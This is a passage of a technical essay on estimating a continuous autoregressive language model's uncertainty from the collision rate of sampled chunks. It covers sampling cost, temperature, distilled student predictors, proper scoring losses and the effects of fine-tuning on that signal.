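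A simple remedy is to compare only the first token or two of each chunk, or to count how many of the four positions agree. Another is to measure the distance between latent vectors, since every pair then contributes a graded value instead of a 0 or 1. The variance formula still holds if the variance of one distance replaces c − c² and the covariance of two distances that share a sample replaces Σp³ − c². If unrelated chunks lie about 16 apart, as roughly assumed earlier, the mean distance among eight samples would have a standard error of about 0.4. If the samples in another context were 14 apart with similar scatter, eight samples would usually be enough to detect the difference, even if neither context produced a match.

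This advantage depends on similar chunks having nearby vectors. Otherwise the mean distance is only a rescaled collision rate, with the same noise. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean distance would be about 11.7 with a standard error of 1.4. Shao and colleagues say their autoencoder puts little emphasis on such semantic structure and list it as a goal for future versions.

### What the samples cost

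Drawing extra vectors from one hidden state takes little compute because CALM's head is small. Decoding them into tokens takes more, because at each of the four positions the decoder compares a 512-dimensional vector with every entry in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. By a rough calculation from the published sizes, this takes about 5 × 10⁸ operations per chunk, which is 45% of all the operations CALM-M needs to generate a chunk and 14% for the larger CALM-XL.

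The next table shows estimates, from the same calculation, of the compute needed to generate text while sampling repeatedly at every chunk, as a multiple of the compute for ordinary generation.

| What the monitor compares | CALM-M, 8 samples | CALM-M, 100 samples | CALM-XL, 8 samples | CALM-XL, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vectors | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Decoded chunks | 4.5 | 50 | 2.6 | 23 |

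The extra draws can run in parallel, so the user's delay would grow by less than these figures. A monitor could also store the hidden states and redraw only at chunks that matter, such as those containing a name or a number.

Measuring the spread between complete answers has no such shortcut. In Seifi and colleagues' comparison of multimodal models, generating five extra answers multiplied the computation by 6, and generating ten multiplied it by 11. Moving from five to ten raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.71, and the share of questions the models could answer with at most 20% errors from 37% to 41%. Five answers gave most of the benefit. An estimate from five samples is very noisy for any one question, but a noisy score can still rank many questions tolerably well.

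For CALM-XL, 100 latent draws at every chunk would take slightly less computation than ten extra answers, and 100 decoded draws about twice as much. Chunk-level draws also can't reveal an error the model made earlier in the text, so beyond a few dozen samples per chunk, the computation is probably better used to generate complete answers.

### CALM's temperature sampler

CALM may already draw many samples when its temperature is lowered, which operators often do to make a model's text more predictable. An ordinary model lowers temperature by rescaling its logits, but CALM's head produces no logits. Shao and colleagues found a method that uses only samples. Sampling at temperature T means choosing each chunk x with probability proportional to P(x)^(1/T). At T = 1/2 this is P(x)², the chance that two draws both give x. The sampler can therefore draw two chunks, output the chunk if they match,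 and start again if they differ. An attempt succeeds with probability c, the collision rate, so each output takes 2/c draws on average, or about 5 draws at c = 0.38 and 160 at c = 0.0125.

Shao and colleagues' approximate sampler wastes fewer draws by drawing a batch and looking for repeats within it. In their example, a batch of ten contains A three times, B twice and five other chunks once each. A forms three matching pairs and B forms one, so the sampler outputs A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. At T = 1/3 it looks for matching triples, and if no chunk occurs often enough, it falls back to pairs and then to single draws. The output distribution approaches the exact one as the batch grows. In their experiments, batch size affected the output more than the nominal temperature did. With T set to 1/3, a batch of about 100 matched the accuracy and diversity of an ordinary Transformer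 at a temperature of 0.6, and a batch of 200 matched it at 0.5. The Transformer had nearly the same BrierLM score as their model.

The counts in each batch could also be used to estimate the collision rate. Shao and colleagues don't propose this, but it follows from the algorithm. In the batch of ten, 4 of the 45 pairs match, so the estimate is 0.09. With a batch of 100, the standard error would be at most about 0.07 for the distributions in the first table. Running a CALM at low temperature could thus provide an estimate of the spread at every chunk with almost no extra computation.

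However, finding exact repeats means decoding every draw, and by the rough estimate above, a batch of 100 would multiply the compute CALM-XL needs for generation by about 23. That increase would far outweigh its published saving of 37% per token over a comparable Transformer. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead can be significant and suggest lighter methods, including changing the scale of the noise that enters the head. They had already tried this for images in EAR, where scaling all the noise corrupted the pictures. They therefore scaled the noise in only one of the three ways it enters the network, by a factor of 0.7. Such a sampler would need only one draw per chunk, so the monitor could no longer get its counts from draws the sampler had already made.

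### Predicting the spread in one pass

A small network can learn to predict how much a language model's answers to a question would vary, so there is no need to sample them at deployment. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each answer each of 4,000 training questions 32 times. An embedding model turned every answer into a vector, which they reduced to 16 dimensions. For each language model, they trained a student network to take the hidden state at the end of the question as input and output a mixture of Gaussians over the answer vectors. The students had between 600,000 and 10 million parameters, while the language models had 3 to 8 billion.

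The student's uncertainty score is −log ∫ q(z)² dz, where q is the predicted density. The integral is the continuous counterpart of the collision rate, and for a mixture of Gaussians it has an exact formula:

∫ q(z)² dz = Σⱼ Σₖ πⱼ πₖ N(μⱼ; μₖ, Vⱼ + Vₖ)

Here πⱼ, μⱼ and Vⱼ are the weight, centre and covariance matrix of component j, and N(a; b, V) is the height at point a of a bell curve with centre b and covariance V. The integral is large when the heavily weighted components are narrow and close together.

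Phillips and colleagues tested how well the score predicts wrong answers on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and an open-ended version of MMLU. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven models.

| Method | Needed at deployment | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 answers | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Spread of the answer vectors | 32 answers | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Student network | One pass | 0.71 | 0.62 |
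| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | One pass | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | One pass | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On TriviaQA, the student did about as well as the 32 samples it replaces, beating them for four of the seven models. It did slightly worse on MMLU. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the student can do better because it bases its predictions partly on a question's resemblance to others. Sampling fails worst when all 32 answers contain the same error, since their measured spread is then zero. The student may still predict some spread in this case, which can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because the student is trained on the same samples.

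The two simpler probes did at least as well as the student on both datasets. However, the student needs neither correctness labels nor a model that compares answers in pairs, and it produces a density that a monitor can use to score any particular answer. That density was good at recognizing answers that belonged to a different question (AUROC 0.90 to 0.99) but poor at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.52 to 0.62).

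Training such a student requires hidden states and samples. CALM can supply both, so the method should carry over, though nobody seems to have tried it. Phillips and colleagues found that performance varied with how closely the student reproduced the measured spread, and they advise checking this match on held-out questions before relying on the student. Testing a student on the dataset it was not trained on lowered AUROC by another 0.04 to 0.05.

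### Which temperature to measure at

Suppose a model gives three outputs the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This raises the collision rate from 0.38 to 0.50 without giving the model any new information. More generally, Srivastava proves that for an ordinary softmax, the collision rate of the next token falls steadily as the temperature rises. Discarding the least likely tokens always raises the collision rate. If a model has 100 equally likely tokens and the decoder keeps 20, the rate goes from 0.01 to 0.05.

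Many operators generate answers at a low temperature, where repeated samples are often identical whether or not the answer is right. Seifi and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.1 and used the highest token entropy in each answer as a confidence signal. On short answers, its AUROC was 0.62 when measured in the same pass and 0.75 when measured in a second pass at a temperature of 1. CALM has no token entropy, but a low temperature would affect its samples just as much, because the distribution would be too sharp to show any alternatives.

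For CALM, sampling at temperature 1 means drawing directly from the head. A monitor of chunks should therefore use these draws, whatever method produces the text the user sees. A monitor of complete answers should also generate its extra answers at temperature 1, which takes less compute than using the batch sampler. The spread of these answers describes a distribution that the user's answer did not come from. This is acceptable if the spread predicts errors, which can only be tested on labelled answers.

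Samples must also come from the same context, because a monitor that pooled them across prompts would measure how varied the prompts are. Srivastava ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 passages at a temperature of 0.1. Two draws of the next token matched 90% of the time within a passage, but only about 2% of the time when drawn from a random mix of the passages, because the likely next token differs between passages.

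### A training loss that narrows the spread

An operator can undo the temperature setting for the monitor's samples, but training changes the head's distribution itself. For example, in the last 50 of 800 epochs of training the EAR image model, Shao and colleagues multiplied the spread term of the energy loss by 0.99, which slightly improved the images but reduced their variety. They suggest similarly fine-tuning CALM with a modified loss to steer its output.

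With a weight w on the spread term, the score is

w E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 E‖x − y‖

and for any w below 1 it is no longer proper. Take two outcomes, of which the first has true probability q. The forecast with the best expected score gives it the probability

p = ½ + (2q − 1)/(2w)

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for a true split of 70/30.

| Weight on the spread term | Best forecast | Collision rate |
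|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70/30 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 70.2/29.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 75/25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 90/10 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 or less | 100/0 | 1 |

EAR's weight of 0.99 is almost harmless, but smaller weights can erase differences in confidence that a low temperature preserves. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns 80/20 into 94/6 and 90/10 into 99/1, so a monitor could still rank the two contexts. With w = 0.5, the model assigns probability 1 to any outcome whose true probability is 75% or more, and recalibration cannot tell those contexts apart.

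A weight above 1 fails differently, because the model could raise its score without limit by moving a small fraction of its samples farther and farther away. The gain in weighted spread would exceed the drop in accuracy. The EAR paper notes that the training loss becomes unbounded in this case.

A developer can steer a model and still use a proper loss. The decision loss that Raeth and Ludwig add to the energy score is proper, and adding a proper loss with a positive weight to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper sum. In the example, the best forecast would stay at 70/30.

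### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Most deployed language models go through further training that rewards good answers. The usual methods rest on an identity that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states for a model p and a reward r:

∇ E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇ log p(x)]

The right-hand side needs log p(x), which CALM can't compute. Standard distillation, which trains a small model to match a large one's probabilities, has the same problem. Shao and colleagues leave both as open questions, and no one appears to have published an answer to either for a continuous autoregressive text model.

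*Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models* (2026) fine-tunes a chemistry model that, like CALM's head, turns noise into an output in one step and has no usable likelihood. For each reaction, the model generates 48 candidates, and training moves it towards those with high rewards relative to the group and away from those with low rewards. CALM could in principle be trained the same way, with chunks or whole answers as the candidates.

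Such training would probably narrow the spread. If it penalizes departures from the original model with strength β, the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 0.5, giving a reward of 1 to only the second output raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.76 and the collision rate from 0.38 to 0.61. The collision rate rises by the same amount whether the rewarded output is true or only pleases whoever assigned the reward.

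Ordinary models show the effect, but not always. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which training on human preferences reduced diversity in summaries but did not meaningfully change it in instruction following.

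The fine-tuning objective seems to affect how good a model's probabilities are. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) compared methods for fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests raised accuracy on their coding benchmarks from 0.48 to 0.54, but the model's probabilities became much worse, with cross-entropy on held-out solutions rising from 0.34 to 0.77. Their method rewards a sampled answer for resembling the reference solution in the model's internal features and penalizes it for resembling the other samples. This reward is a kernel score, which is strictly proper if the features are rich enough. The method reached an accuracy of 0.55 and lowered the cross-entropy to 0.21.

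That method still needs log-probabilities for its updates, so CALM can't adopt it unchanged. But CALM's energy loss has the same two components, and its gradients flow directly through the samples. The result gives some reason to expect that a developer could fine-tune CALM on good answers with the full energy loss without making its spread a less reliable signal of confidence. Jelassi and colleagues also offer the option of shrinking the penalty on resemblance, which would bring back the distortion in the table above.

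Skobelev and colleagues measured spread by dividing a model's collision rate by that of real human answers to the same prompt, so a ratio above 1 means the model varies too little. Before fine-tuning, three of four small Gemma and Qwen models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of solutions instead of exact text, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied too much. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programming problems.

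They also prove that the gap between the two collision rates is at most √KL(Q‖P). A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.1. The bound explains why more data helps, but nobody can calculate it for CALM because the model's divergence from real text is unknown.

Distillation through samples would avoid the need for probabilities, but the result would depend on the temperature of the teacher's samples. A student trained with a strictly proper score learns the distribution of its training data. If the teacher generated that data at a temperature of 0.5, the student's plain draws would have the sharpened collision rate of 0.50, and the monitor would have no wider distribution to sample from. Srivastava's experiment shows that the outcome can be more complicated. GPT-2, trained for nine rounds on its own output, used words more repetitively when the training samples came from temperatures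 below about 0.96, and less repetitively above that. At a temperature of 1, it lost 43% of its distinct words, yet the chance that two random words from its text matched fell by about half. These figures describe word frequencies over whole texts, not repeated answers to one question, but they suggest that a model can degrade even as the spread of its output widens.

### Keeping the measurement comparable

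Srivastava measured every model with the same sampler at fixed settings, which made it possible to compare models trained at different temperatures. Anyone deploying CALM should likewise fix the temperature, the noise scale and the rule for comparing samples in the monitor's draws, even if the settings for the user's text change.

The number of samples has to stay fixed too, because a threshold fitted with one sample size is wrong for another, even though the estimate is right on average for any number. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the estimated collision rate is below 0.3. If three possible outputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true rate is 0.38, and the monitor would raise a false alarm 62% of the time with two samples and 22% of the time with ten. With 100 samples it never would, because at least 32% of the pairs among 100 draws from three outputs must match.

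The draws must also be independent. Srivastava describes a case in which researchers traced a rapid loss of vocabulary in self-trained models to serving software that reused random draws across requests. Changing the seeds removed the rapid loss. In CALM, two requests with the same seed would feed the head identical noise, and the monitor would measure perfect agreement regardless of the model's confidence.

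If only the monitor's settings change, the deployer can reuse the old labelled answers, redraw the samples and refit the threshold. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation changes both which answers are wrong and how much the answers vary. The deployer then needs to collect and label answers from the new model, and should check whether high spread is still associated with errors.
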